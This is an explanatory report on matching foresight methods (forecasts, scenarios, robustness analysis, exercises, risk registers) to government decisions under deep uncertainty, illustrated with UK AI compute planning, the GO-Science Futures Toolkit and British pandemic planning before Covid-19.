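# Choosing foresight and scenario methods for government planning under deep uncertainty

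## What foresight methods do and what decides the choice between them

Foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to improve current decisions. Governments use it because many public decisions produce results years after ministers make them, in conditions nobody could observe at the time. Its methods range from estimating the probability of a single event to rehearsing a crisis in a tabletop exercise. They differ considerably in cost, speed and what they give officials to use.

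Public spending on computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) shows why planning under deep uncertainty is difficult. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public computing for research by 2030. Over £1 billion of it will expand the national AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, a measure of calculations per second. The roadmap also forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suited to AI by 2030, three times its total data-centre capacity in 2025. Demand could be much higher if AI improves and spreads faster than expected. Sites on this scale take years to plan, finance and supply with power, so a ministry has to commit money this year to capacity whose value depends on what AI can do in 2030.

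Specialists cannot tell the ministry how capable AI will become. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and consulted experts. They concluded that nobody could rule out either a plateau at roughly the October 2025 level or systems that broadly surpass people by 2030. AI has improved since then, so a plateau would now be at a higher level, but the upper end of the range has not fallen.

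### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A forecast states how likely a defined event or value is by a given date. An example would be "There is a 70 per cent chance that British demand for AI data centres will pass 6 gigawatts before the end of 2030", which anyone could check in January 2031. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test a plan and usually attach no probability to them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, labels its scenarios "not predictions" and treats their likelihood as out of scope.

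Foresight in the wide sense covers both forecasting and scenario methods, but usage varies. The OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation's *Futures & Foresight* treats strategic foresight as a complement to forecasting and does not, strictly speaking, count risk assessment as a foresight method. The wide sense suits an official choosing between methods, because a forecasting panel and a scenario workshop draw on the same budget.

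Which foresight method is worth funding depends partly on the kind of ignorance involved. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) traces the modern distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" only for the part of the unknown that people can calculate. An insurer with long records of house fires faces risk because it knows the odds of a fire but not which house will burn. Under ordinary uncertainty, nobody has reliable odds, but people can list the few outcomes that matter and broadly agree on how things work. Keeping an umbrella in the car is a sensible response to this kind of uncertainty.

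Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe how the parts of a system interact, what probabilities to give the main unknowns, or how to value the possible outcomes. This standard definition comes from a 2003 study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, and Marchau and colleagues adopt it. The computing decision meets all three conditions. Researchers dispute whether more data and processing power will keep improving AI. Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Officials can reasonably differ over how much it is worth paying to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers.

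*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the usual procedure of decision theory. The analyst lists the options as rows and the possible futures as columns, fills in the consequences, and picks the row with the highest probability-weighted average value. To see the practical consequence, suppose the ministry has two options and two futures, with these invented net benefits.

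| | AI progress stalls | AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | −£2bn | +£4bn |
| Build half, reserve land and power for the rest | £0 | +£3bn |

Let *p* be the probability of acceleration. Building everything is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and building half is worth 3*p*, so building everything is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A ministry with a trustworthy forecast of 80 per cent should therefore build everything, and it would gain nothing from learning whether the true figure was 75 or 85. If credible experts' estimates range from 30 to 90 per cent, the calculation no longer shows which option is better.

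The ministry can still compare how far each plan might fall short of the better choice. Building everything leaves it £2 billion worse off than building half if progress stalls, while building half forgoes £1 billion of benefit if progress accelerates. By this measure, the half build is more robust. A robust plan does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Real cases are harder because the parties also dispute the figures in the table, and the future that arrives may not be one of those listed. That is why, as Helgeson observes, much applied work on deep uncertainty goes into drawing up the table rather than into the rule for choosing a plan from it. That work includes identifying options such as the half build, which is available only because someone thought of reserving the land.

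Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further, arguing that advice based on predictions can, in such conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The arithmetic above supports a milder view, in which a forecast still helps wherever all credible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

### Five families of method

A probability forecast estimates how likely a defined event is to happen by a set date. The estimate can come from a single forecaster, a panel or a prediction market. The main advantage of these forecasts is that anyone can score them against what happened once the date has passed, but this works only for questions precise enough to have a clear answer.

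A scenario set describes a few contrasting futures. Scenario builders usually start with factors they judge both highly important and highly uncertain, called critical uncertainties, and combine different outcomes of each into coherent stories. Officials then work out how a policy would fare in each story, a step known as wind-tunnelling.

Robustness analysis starts with a plan, which analysts test against a large number of futures, often on a computer. They identify the conditions in which the plan fails and revise it until it works in most of those futures. An adaptive plan also includes signposts, which are observable signs that the plan needs review or change, and actions to take when they appear. Planners choose both in advance.

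Crisis exercises take officials through a simulated emergency and make them decide with limited time and information. They mainly produce a list of gaps, such as powers that no department holds or facts that nobody can get in time.

Risk registers list the hazards that a government takes seriously, with an estimate of likelihood and damage for each. In registers built on a worst case, planners describe one severe but plausible version of each hazard, which then determines the size of stockpiles and the content of emergency plans.

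Practitioners disagree about where the second family stops being useful. The Government Office for Science presents scenarios as a way to navigate deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues place conventional scenario planning one level of uncertainty below that, where a few futures cover most of what matters. They warn that a plan that does well in four or five scenarios can fail badly if reality falls outside them, and that scenario writers have tended to stay close to business as usual. Popper, one of the book's editors, helped to develop a rival approach based on robustness analysis, so the criticism is not impartial. But Marchau and colleagues also concede that such analysis is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is deep, the government has many options, and the system is too complex for experts to link policies to results by intuition. If experts can make that link by intuition, scenarios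 may be enough.

### How far ahead, with what means, and for what result

The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* says the choice of approach depends on the question being asked and how far ahead one wants to look. It adds that methods differ in the knowledge, skills and resources they need. These points give three questions to ask about each of the eight cases that follow.

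The choice of method depends partly on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the study must look. Marchau and colleagues use the Channel Tunnel's passenger forecasts as a warning example. The forecasts had to hold for decades because the tunnel would need that long to earn back its cost. Most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after opening in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached the predicted number of passengers. A projection from current conditions was poorly suited to a period in which the competitors themselves could change, but part of the failure was simple omission, since the ferry companies' reaction was foreseeable in the short term. The number of years can also be a misleading measure of the horizon because some fields change faster than others. A road authority may see little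 change in four years, while a ministry buying AI chips may see several generations of the product.

The choice of method depends partly on the time, staff, money and data available. Helgeson gives an example of a poor fit from climate adaptation, where the default approach is to project a region's future climate in detail before considering what a city might do. The projections can be slow and expensive, and the modellers have to decide early which variables to get right, which may not be the ones that matter to the city's decision.

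A less demanding method starts from the point at which the plan fails. In a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, Casey Brown and colleagues (2012) set a target of a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. They then worked backwards to the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing reservoirs would miss it. This divided possible future climates into two groups, too dry and wet enough, and climate scientists had only to judge how likely each was. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a disastrous one. A ministry with two analysts and six weeks could likewise work out what level of demand would make the half build of its data centres inadequate before it pays anyone to model AI progress in detail.

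The choice of method depends partly on whether the official needs a probability, a set of scenarios, a tested plan or a list of gaps. A good study that produces the wrong type of output does not help the official. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. An official who wants to prevent the event learns little from this forecast about whether a given policy would change the odds. The report recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outlook would shift under different choices. The limitation of a single probability matters less to a government that cannot influence the event and only has to prepare for it. For the ministry in the table above, a probability alone would supply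 the missing number.

Scenario sets can also fall short by exploring possible worlds without focusing on what government must be able to do in them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes this criticism of *AI Scenarios 2030*. The Government Office for Science deliberately kept its scenarios broad so that each department could work out the implications for its own field. That division of labour is fair, but a department will not get a plan unless it budgets for this further work as well as for reading the scenarios.

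### Turnaround and AI timelines

Turnaround is the time from commissioning a study to having results that officials can use. In a slow-moving field it is mostly a matter of convenience. A report on flood defences that arrives a year late, for example, is still largely accurate because the river has changed little. When the subject changes fast, turnaround becomes a fourth constraint alongside horizon, resources and output, and it can rule out a method that meets the other three.

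The British government's AI scenarios show that the evidence behind scenarios can date much faster than their framework. The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. Within that period, the testing organisation METR found that the software tasks leading AI systems complete about half the time grew from those taking a skilled person roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to those taking 12 hours in February 2026. METR calls this measure a time horizon, which is unrelated to a planning horizon. When the Office revised the scenarios, it rewrote all the supporting evidence but kept the critical uncertainties broadly the same.

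Other bodies have responded by publishing more often. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began as an annual volume. By October 2025 it had a first interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which says at the start that AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) promises further updates and thematic briefs during the year. Sarma and colleagues tried to shorten the work by having language models draft most of their text. They say this let a small team cover more literature more quickly. But they also had to correct wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so some of the time saved in drafting went into checking.

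Much of the pressure to finish foresight work quickly comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Definitions vary, which affects forecasts. Some authors compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best expert in each field. Some forecasters mean the first such system inside a company, while economists often mean the point at which its effects appear in productivity and employment. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated level are called AI timelines, and "short" timelines put it within a few years. Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement over timelines, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

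The sooner planners expect a change, the less time they have to study it and act. Suppose a ministry thinks AI will transform the demand for computing within four years, and a new site takes three years to build. That leaves one year for the study, the ministerial decision and the procurement. If the ministry shortens its estimate to three years, no study can help it finish the site in time, and foresight work is useful only for things it can do sooner, such as renting capacity or deciding who takes charge in an emergency.

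## The UK Futures Toolkit: official advice on matching method to purpose

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the British prime minister and Cabinet on scientific evidence and long-term thinking. Its manual *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), written with the firm SAMI Consulting, shows officials with little or no experience how to do foresight work themselves. It covers twelve tools, grouped by whether they help a team find out what is changing, work out what that could mean, or decide what to do.

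Every project begins with a scoping question, which sets the boundaries of the subject and the planning horizon. The boundaries matter because a study of the future of the car could easily miss changes that a study of the future of mobility would catch. GO-Science tells officials to look past the next election, to 10 or 20 years ahead or more. Scenarios should be set at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20. GO-Science's AI scenarios for 2030, which it built partly with these tools, no longer meet that minimum because 2030 is now less than five years away.

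| Tool | What it produces | Participants | Time | Skill or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Ranked issues, with points of agreement and dispute | 12–16 experts, 1–2 organisers | Ideally 3–6 months | Recruiting a varied panel and chasing replies |
| Seven Questions | Interview notes and a paper on the main issues | Two interviewers at a time | About 1 hour per interview, plus writing up | Listening without prompting |
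| Horizon scanning | Report on trends and possible developments | 2–3 organisers, about 10 scanners to start | Several weeks, or continuous | Fairly simple; needs some intuition |
| Three Horizons | Diagram of what is fading, emerging and in transition | At least 10 | At least 3.5 hours | Experienced facilitator advisable for newcomers |
| Driver mapping | Forces for change, sorted by importance and certainty | At least 6 | About 2 hours | Exposing the group to enough outside ideas |
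| SWOT | Strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats | Up to 12 | 2 hours | Honesty about weaknesses |
| Scenarios | Stories of several different futures | At least 8–12 | At least 4–5 hours, plus writing up | Experience with futures workshops particularly useful |
| Visioning | Shared goal and steps towards it | At least 6–10 | At least 2–3 hours | Getting people past present obstacles |
| Futures Wheels | Map of a change's direct and indirect effects | At least 6 | 90 minutes per wheel | Speculative by nature |
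| Policy stress-testing | Judgement of each option in each scenario | Up to 16 | 1.5–2 hours | Countering groupthink and defensiveness |
| Roadmapping | Ordered steps towards a goal | Usually 4–20 | At least half a day | Finding which steps depend on others |
| Backcasting | Action plan worked back from a desired future | 8–16 | 4–5 hours over two workshops | Including events outside the team's control |

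Most of these tools are workshops that fit into a day. The manual gives hours and numbers of people but no prices, so a department has to work out the cost from staff time and any outside help.

### From first workshop to tested policy

GO-Science combines the tools into seven "pathways" for different purposes. Three are for testing policy options. The quickest takes one day or two half-days and uses existing scenarios. A fuller version, in which the team writes its own scenarios, takes several weeks. The most thorough uses nine of the twelve tools and can take several weeks or months. The other four pathways are for gathering intelligence on a new subject, agreeing a shared vision, exploring how a policy area might change, and identifying gaps in knowledge to guide research.

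GO-Science suggests that a team can complete the intelligence pathway in six weeks, but a full Delphi study takes at least twelve. A team with six weeks would have to rely on interviews or run a shortened Delphi panel.

The several-week version, for 10 to 20 people, shows how the tools fit together. The team may start by interviewing colleagues and outside experts, asking, for example, what they would want to learn from a time-traveller who knew how things turned out. Then, in a two-hour driver-mapping workshop, participants list the forces changing the policy area and place each on a grid by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. The team should aim to find at least ten critical uncertainties.

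In the scenario workshop, participants turn each critical uncertainty into an axis between two opposite outcomes, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. They group related axes and choose two that are independent. Crossing these gives a grid of four boxes, and participants describe what life would be like in each. GO-Science's Net Zero Society project used this method to look at how British society might change by 2050. One axis covered social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other covered growth and technological progress. The four scenarios included "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society".

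The team then lists the opportunities and threats in each scenario and stress-tests its policies. Each small group takes one scenario, assumes that it has come true, and judges whether each policy option is robust, redundant or needs changing. Options that work in every scenario can go ahead, those that work in only some are changed or become contingency plans, and those that work in none go back for revision. The final product is a written record of the scenarios and test results, with suggested changes to the policy.

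The stated times for the four core workshops add up to roughly ten hours, or between 95 and 220 hours of participants' time, depending on how many attend. Preparation, research and writing must therefore take up much of the several weeks.

GO-Science describes a single stress-testing workshop as "rough and ready" and says complex policies may need several rounds. The three labels also do not show how badly an option fails. If a group marked the full data-centre build in the earlier example as needing modification, the minister would not know whether the potential loss was £2 billion or £20 million.

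There is little evidence that futures work improves decisions. GO-Science concedes that an effect is hard to prove afterwards, since the benefit may be a new idea or a bad idea avoided. POST's *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, found that nobody had evaluated futures work both systematically and openly. It also cited National School of Government research showing that many departments had "tempered" their scenarios before presenting them to boards and ministers. Softening scenarios in this way makes it too easy for a policy to pass a stress test against them.

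### Horizon scanning, Delphi and backcasting

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of change. The organisers recruit scanners from varied backgrounds and choose sources beyond the organisation's usual reading, such as foreign newspapers, industry journals and researchers' social media posts. Each scanner writes roughly one page a week on a single development, explaining how it relates to the policy area and why it matters. Ten scanners produce about 60 pages in six weeks. The organisers file them by date, source and category, partly to check that the group is not writing only about technology.

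In a half-day workshop, the group sorts the developments by likelihood and impact and considers whether current policy already allows for them. It then chooses perhaps four to eight for the final report, including some unlikely ones that would have a large effect. A team short of time can summarise other organisations' scans instead, though GO-Science warns that the result will inevitably be out of date.

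Delphi is a survey of experts in several rounds. Replies are anonymous, which makes it easier for a panellist to disagree with someone more eminent. After agreeing an open question and recruiting a panel, the organisers ask each expert for around ten issues. A panel of 12 to 16 supplies 120 to 160 suggestions, which the organisers merge into a shorter list. In the second round, each expert picks the ten most important issues, without ranking them. In the third, the experts rate the roughly 40 per cent of issues with the most votes for importance and, if useful, for how urgently government needs to respond.

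The organisers average the ratings and write up the results. GO-Science advises them not to discard the low-scoring issues, which may need more research or become controversial later. If the experts agree to give up their anonymity, they can meet in a workshop to explore why they differed. Panels can be much larger than the recommended size. The Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to an online Delphi on changes in the British food system over ten years, and the results helped to focus its research programme for the next two years.

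Backcasting starts from a future that the participants want and works backwards:

1. The facilitator presents the preferred future, often taken from an earlier scenario or visioning exercise.
2. Participants describe how it differs from the present.
3. They build a timeline back to today, asking at each point what had to happen first, and mark the critical events.
4. They score each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control.
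5. For events they can control, they identify the winners and losers, the obstacles and what to do now.
6. For the rest, they work out who has control and how to influence them.
7. They combine the results into an action plan.

In a 90-minute version of backcasting, one group plans forwards from today while another works backwards from the goal, and then participants compare the two timelines. Backcasting suits a goal the government has chosen, such as net zero emissions. It is less useful for preparing for a pandemic or a sudden advance in AI abroad.

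### How organisations choose in practice

GO-Science says there is no single right approach and that officials should choose tools to suit the policy question. Popper (2008), in *How are foresight methods selected?*, analysed 886 foresight exercises from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Australia to see what organisers had done in practice. He classified methods as qualitative (such as scenarios and expert panels), quantitative (such as modelling and trend extrapolation) or semi-quantitative (such as Delphi, which turns expert judgements into numbers). He also placed each method on a "Foresight Diamond" according to how much it drew on creativity, expertise, interaction and evidence.

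The average exercise used five or six methods. Literature reviews, expert panels and scenarios were the most common, while 15 per cent of exercises used Delphi. Popper then rated the influence of eleven factors on the choice of methods. His ratings for the factors most relevant to officials are below.

| Factor | Influence | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of methods | Very high | Some methods tend to appear together, such as brainstorming and Delphi |
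| Intended output | Moderately high | Forecasts and scenarios drew more on extrapolation and modelling |
| Planning horizon | Moderate | Longer horizons went with more scenarios, expert panels and scanning, and less Delphi |
| Number of participants | Moderate | Delphi was much more common in large exercises |
| Budget and duration | Not among the eleven factors | |

These ratings are Popper's reading of how often methods appeared under different conditions, so they do not establish causes. He acknowledges, for instance, that a study may have few participants because its organisers did not choose a participatory method. He also rates the "nature" of a method as highly influential because organisers favour qualitative ones, but 15 of the 24 methods he classified were qualitative to begin with. The ratings also omit budget and duration, which is a more serious problem for a ministry, since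 an organiser with six weeks may never have considered a six-month Delphi.

Popper largely agrees with the sceptical view that organisations use the methods they already know, or whatever their facilitator sells. He concludes that "intuition, insight, impulsiveness" and sometimes inexperience had dominated the choice, and he says that researchers and consultants promote particular methods, even if unintentionally. But none of his eleven factors covers who facilitated an exercise or what methods they had used before, so this is mostly his judgement as an experienced practitioner.

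The indirect evidence partly supports the sceptic. Methods varied little between sectors as different as manufacturing and education, but a good deal between regions. South American exercises were more likely to use structural analysis and relevance trees, which Popper attributes to a "methodological lock-in" created by the region's early practitioners. He found no Delphi studies in more than 100 North American exercises, although the method comes from the United States. The regional figures are imperfect, because his correspondents recorded cases inconsistently and a single country could distort a group. Still, needs alone are unlikely to explain the regional differences. The choice of methods was also linked to planning horizon and output, which suggests that organisers paid some attention to purpose.

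In *Showcasing Perspectives*, Winter (2026) found a similar concentration on a few methods among 69 European foresight projects on research and innovation. Scenarios featured in 64 per cent of the projects and horizon scanning in 48 per cent, but policy stress-testing in only 7 per cent. This suggests that many teams write scenarios without then using them to test policies, which would show officials what to change. However, some of the projects set research priorities and may have had no policy ready to test. Service providers made up 61 per cent of Winter's respondents, so the sample leans towards people who sell foresight.

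A team's familiarity with a method can also be a good reason to choose it. *Foresight activities within the EU Agencies Network on Scientific Advice (EU-ANSA) 2019–2024* (Ranieri, Chatzichristou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 EU agencies and found that starting with established approaches often built confidence and made room for later experiments. A team that knows how to run a scenario workshop may learn more from one than from a badly run Delphi.

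The British system also involves commercial interests. A consultancy helped write the toolkit, and the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) directs departments that need more help to a list of 35 approved suppliers. But GO-Science also trains civil servants to use the tools themselves, and *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (GO-Science, 2023) announced free facilitator guides and workshop templates, which reduce the need to hire anyone.

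### Missing methods

The toolkit has no procedure for estimating the probability of a defined event. GO-Science contrasts futures thinking with forecasting, which it describes mainly as projecting past trends through a model built on fixed assumptions about how the system works. Such models become less reliable as the world changes, but this criticism does not apply in the same way to people who estimate the chance of an event from many kinds of evidence and revise their estimates as news arrives.

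Even the toolkit's version of Delphi does not use probabilities. GO-Science's panels rate importance and urgency, whereas POST described Delphi as a survey, usually of experts, on how likely certain events are. POST also noted that Japan had used Delphi for national technology forecasts since 1971. GO-Science's horizon scanners judge likelihood, but only as high or low.

The Toolkit also omits computational robustness analysis. The nearest equivalent is stress-testing, which usually covers four futures, whereas a computer could cover thousands. Morphological analysis, another way to build scenarios, considers more than two uncertainties at once and rules out combinations that could not occur together, but it still produces only a few narrative scenarios. GO-Science tells teams to monitor events after a stress test but doesn't explain how to choose signposts or set the level at which each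 should trigger a change of plan.

The 2025 edition of the Brief Guide does not fill these gaps. In it, the Government Office for Science repeats the seven pathways and gives one worked example, a scenario grid. For uncertainty in analysis, it links to a separate toolkit for government analysts, which the Government Actuary's Department helped to develop. The toolkit covers how to agree on the use of uncertainty and how to identify, measure and communicate it. This is useful to analysts who already have a model, but policy officials still have no advice on when to commission a forecast instead of a scenario workshop.

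The ministry deciding on data centres could not use any of the three testing pathways to find out whether the chance of rapid AI progress was above the two-thirds threshold.

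## British pandemic planning before Covid-19: preparing for one worst case

Unlike users of the Futures Toolkit, Britain's emergency planners estimate how likely defined events are. They record the estimates in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, began producing an assessment of domestic emergencies in 2005, looking five years ahead. From 2010 it also produced an assessment of wider security risks, looking 20 years ahead. It merged the two in 2019.

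### How a risk gets its place on the grid

Each risk belongs to a government department, whose officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario for impact and likelihood, as *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains. The impact score runs from 1 to 5 and reflects the most severe consequences across seven categories, including harm to people, economic damage and loss of essential services. Likelihood falls into one of five bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. Expert panels challenge the scores, which together determine the risk's position on a grid.

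The planning horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts such as cyber attacks it is two years, because those threats change faster. Earlier editions also left out very unlikely risks. In 2014 and 2016 the Secretariat excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. In 2019 it excluded those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years.

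Pandemic influenza topped the government's assessments from 2005 until Covid-19. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. That compounds to about 14 per cent over five years. The briefing put deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000.

The 3 per cent figure was the annual chance of an influenza pandemic of any severity, while the 750,000 deaths were for the worst plausible one. A minister could easily have concluded that a pandemic that deadly had a 3 per cent chance of occurring each year. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already warned that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction.

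### The planning figures and what lay behind them

The worst case in the Department of Health's 2011 influenza strategy was that half the population would have symptoms and 2.5 per cent of those people would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. Between 1 and 4 per cent of people with symptoms would need hospital care, or 335,000 to 1.34 million patients. The department told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

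The national assessments had one other scenario for a new human disease, and it was thousands of times smaller.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million ill | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

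The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. In 2013, the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had called an event of that size probable, but said nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The department still used SARS as its only model.

Planners expected basic contact tracing to contain the SARS-like outbreak, but thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain pandemic influenza abroad or on arrival. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2011 strategy relied on voluntary compliance with official advice and encouraged healthy people to carry on with normal life for as long as possible.

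Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build mass testing and tracing. Influenza planners thought tracing would achieve little, and the other scenario required it for only a few thousand people. Covid-19 was caused by a non-influenza virus that spread on a pandemic scale, a combination neither scenario covered.

### Exercise Cygnus

The government rehearsed its influenza plans from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published report of the exercise, records more than 950 participants from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. Their three days amount to as much as 2,850 person-days, excluding preparation. Planning for the exercise began in 2014, stopped because of the Ebola outbreak and restarted in December 2015. The report is dated July 2017, 19 months after the restart.

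Participants mostly stayed at their usual workplaces and dealt with each other by telephone and email, as they would in a real pandemic. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, two of them chaired by ministers. The scenario began in the seventh week of the response. Up to half the population would fall ill, between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die, and the government had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it. Starting this late put hospitals and mortuaries under pressure. It also skipped the weeks in which officials would have had to decide whether to try to stop the virus spreading.

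Public Health England concluded that the command structures were sound but that plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local responders doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge. Participants discussed mass burials and rationing treatment across the population without evidence of how the public would react. The agency drew 22 lessons and suggested that the government consider reviewing the 2011 strategy.

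In October 2020, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. The government's main example was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which ministers could quickly adapt for Covid-19. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that NHS England also followed up in September 2018 by sponsoring Exercise Pica, a separate exercise on family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out.

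The strategy did not change. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", but the Inquiry found that they had only minor changes in mind. Harry Lambert reported in the *New Statesman* that the plans had been "tested and failed" without being rewritten. The test's full findings became public only through a leak in 2020, so for almost three years few people outside government could ask what had happened to them.

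### What the Inquiry found

The Inquiry identified five flaws in the way the government assessed risk:

- It relied too heavily on influenza as the only pandemic scenario, and on how likely that scenario was.
- It planned to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it.
- It paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, can set off others.
- It neglected the long-term ill health and poverty that make some people more vulnerable.
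- It did not connect the assessment to what the country was able to do.

Lockdown illustrates the third flaw. The economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and nobody had assessed that risk beforehand. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the head of the Secretariat in July 2019 to say that its method did not capture links between risks well enough.

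The Inquiry recommended an approach that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios". Governments should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention as well as consequences, and take account of their actual capabilities. The Royal Academy of Engineering had proposed something similar in September 2021, after the first external review of the risk assessment. It also argued, and the Inquiry agreed, that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate with confidence for every risk.

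### Which mistake mattered most

Putting influenza first was defensible, because experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry says it still is. But planners wrongly assumed that any other new disease would stay as small as SARS. The Inquiry found that SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus disease, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. It therefore rejected several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

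Another scenario alone may not have been enough. Hancock told the Inquiry that assuming nobody could stop a pandemic was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him about the doctrine, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed. Their view is persuasive, because a coronavirus scenario that again left out countermeasures would only have given departments a second set of figures for hospital beds and burials. Asking what it would take to halve the spread of influenza would have forced planners to consider testing, isolation and school closures, all of which mattered in 2020.

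A wider range of scenarios might still have exposed the assumption. Planners could dismiss contact tracing while the only pandemic they considered was influenza, which spreads very quickly from person to person. A scenario with a slower-spreading virus on the same scale would have made them consider how many tracers and tests the country would need.

The failure to act on Cygnus did separate harm, because its warnings about social care and stretched local services applied to any severe pandemic, and the draft bill shows that work on influenza could carry over to another disease. But even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons, it would still have had no plan for mass testing or lockdown. Ministers later acknowledged that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19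 inquiry finds* (2024), a news account, quotes the Inquiry's finding that no exercise before Covid-19 had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns.

The most damaging fault was therefore the assumption that a pandemic would run its course, because it shaped the scenario, the strategy and the exercise. Since the exercise rested on that assumption, it could reveal a lack of capacity but hardly a mistake in the plan's aim.

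### The case for a single worst case

A worst case gives planners a number to work with. A hospital manager who knows that 4 per cent of patients will need a bed can calculate a shortfall, and an official buying medicines can decide how many courses to order. The Inquiry wanted the strategy to cover diseases that kill from 0.01 to 10 per cent of the people who fall ill. If half the population fell ill, deaths would range from about 3,350 to 3.35 million. Planners would have to choose a point in that range before they could decide how large a stockpile to buy.

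More scenarios also mean more work. Katharine Hammond told the Inquiry that the Secretariat, which she ran from 2016 to 2020, did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. In her view, the system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed and then relied on adapting them quickly. The size of the register gives her some support, since the 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and three scenarios for each would mean drafting, scoring and reviewing 261. Whitty thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when all else fails.

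These are good reasons to keep a worst case, but they don't justify having only one pandemic scenario. Only a few risks could disrupt the whole country, and the government could write several scenarios for each of those and one for each of the rest. It could still use the worst case to decide how much to stockpile, and the wider set to decide what kinds of capability it needs. Hammond's argument about adapting capabilities also depends on having some to adapt, and in 2020 the country had no large testing and tracing system to expand.

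### Changes since the pandemic

The government replaced the influenza scenario with a generic one in 2022. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, the worst case is a respiratory pandemic caused by any pathogen, known or unknown, with no assumption about how it spreads. But 4 per cent of people with symptoms still need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die, the same figures as the upper end of the 2011 influenza strategy. The scenario is also still "unmitigated", so it still doesn't help officials decide how far to try to stop a pandemic.

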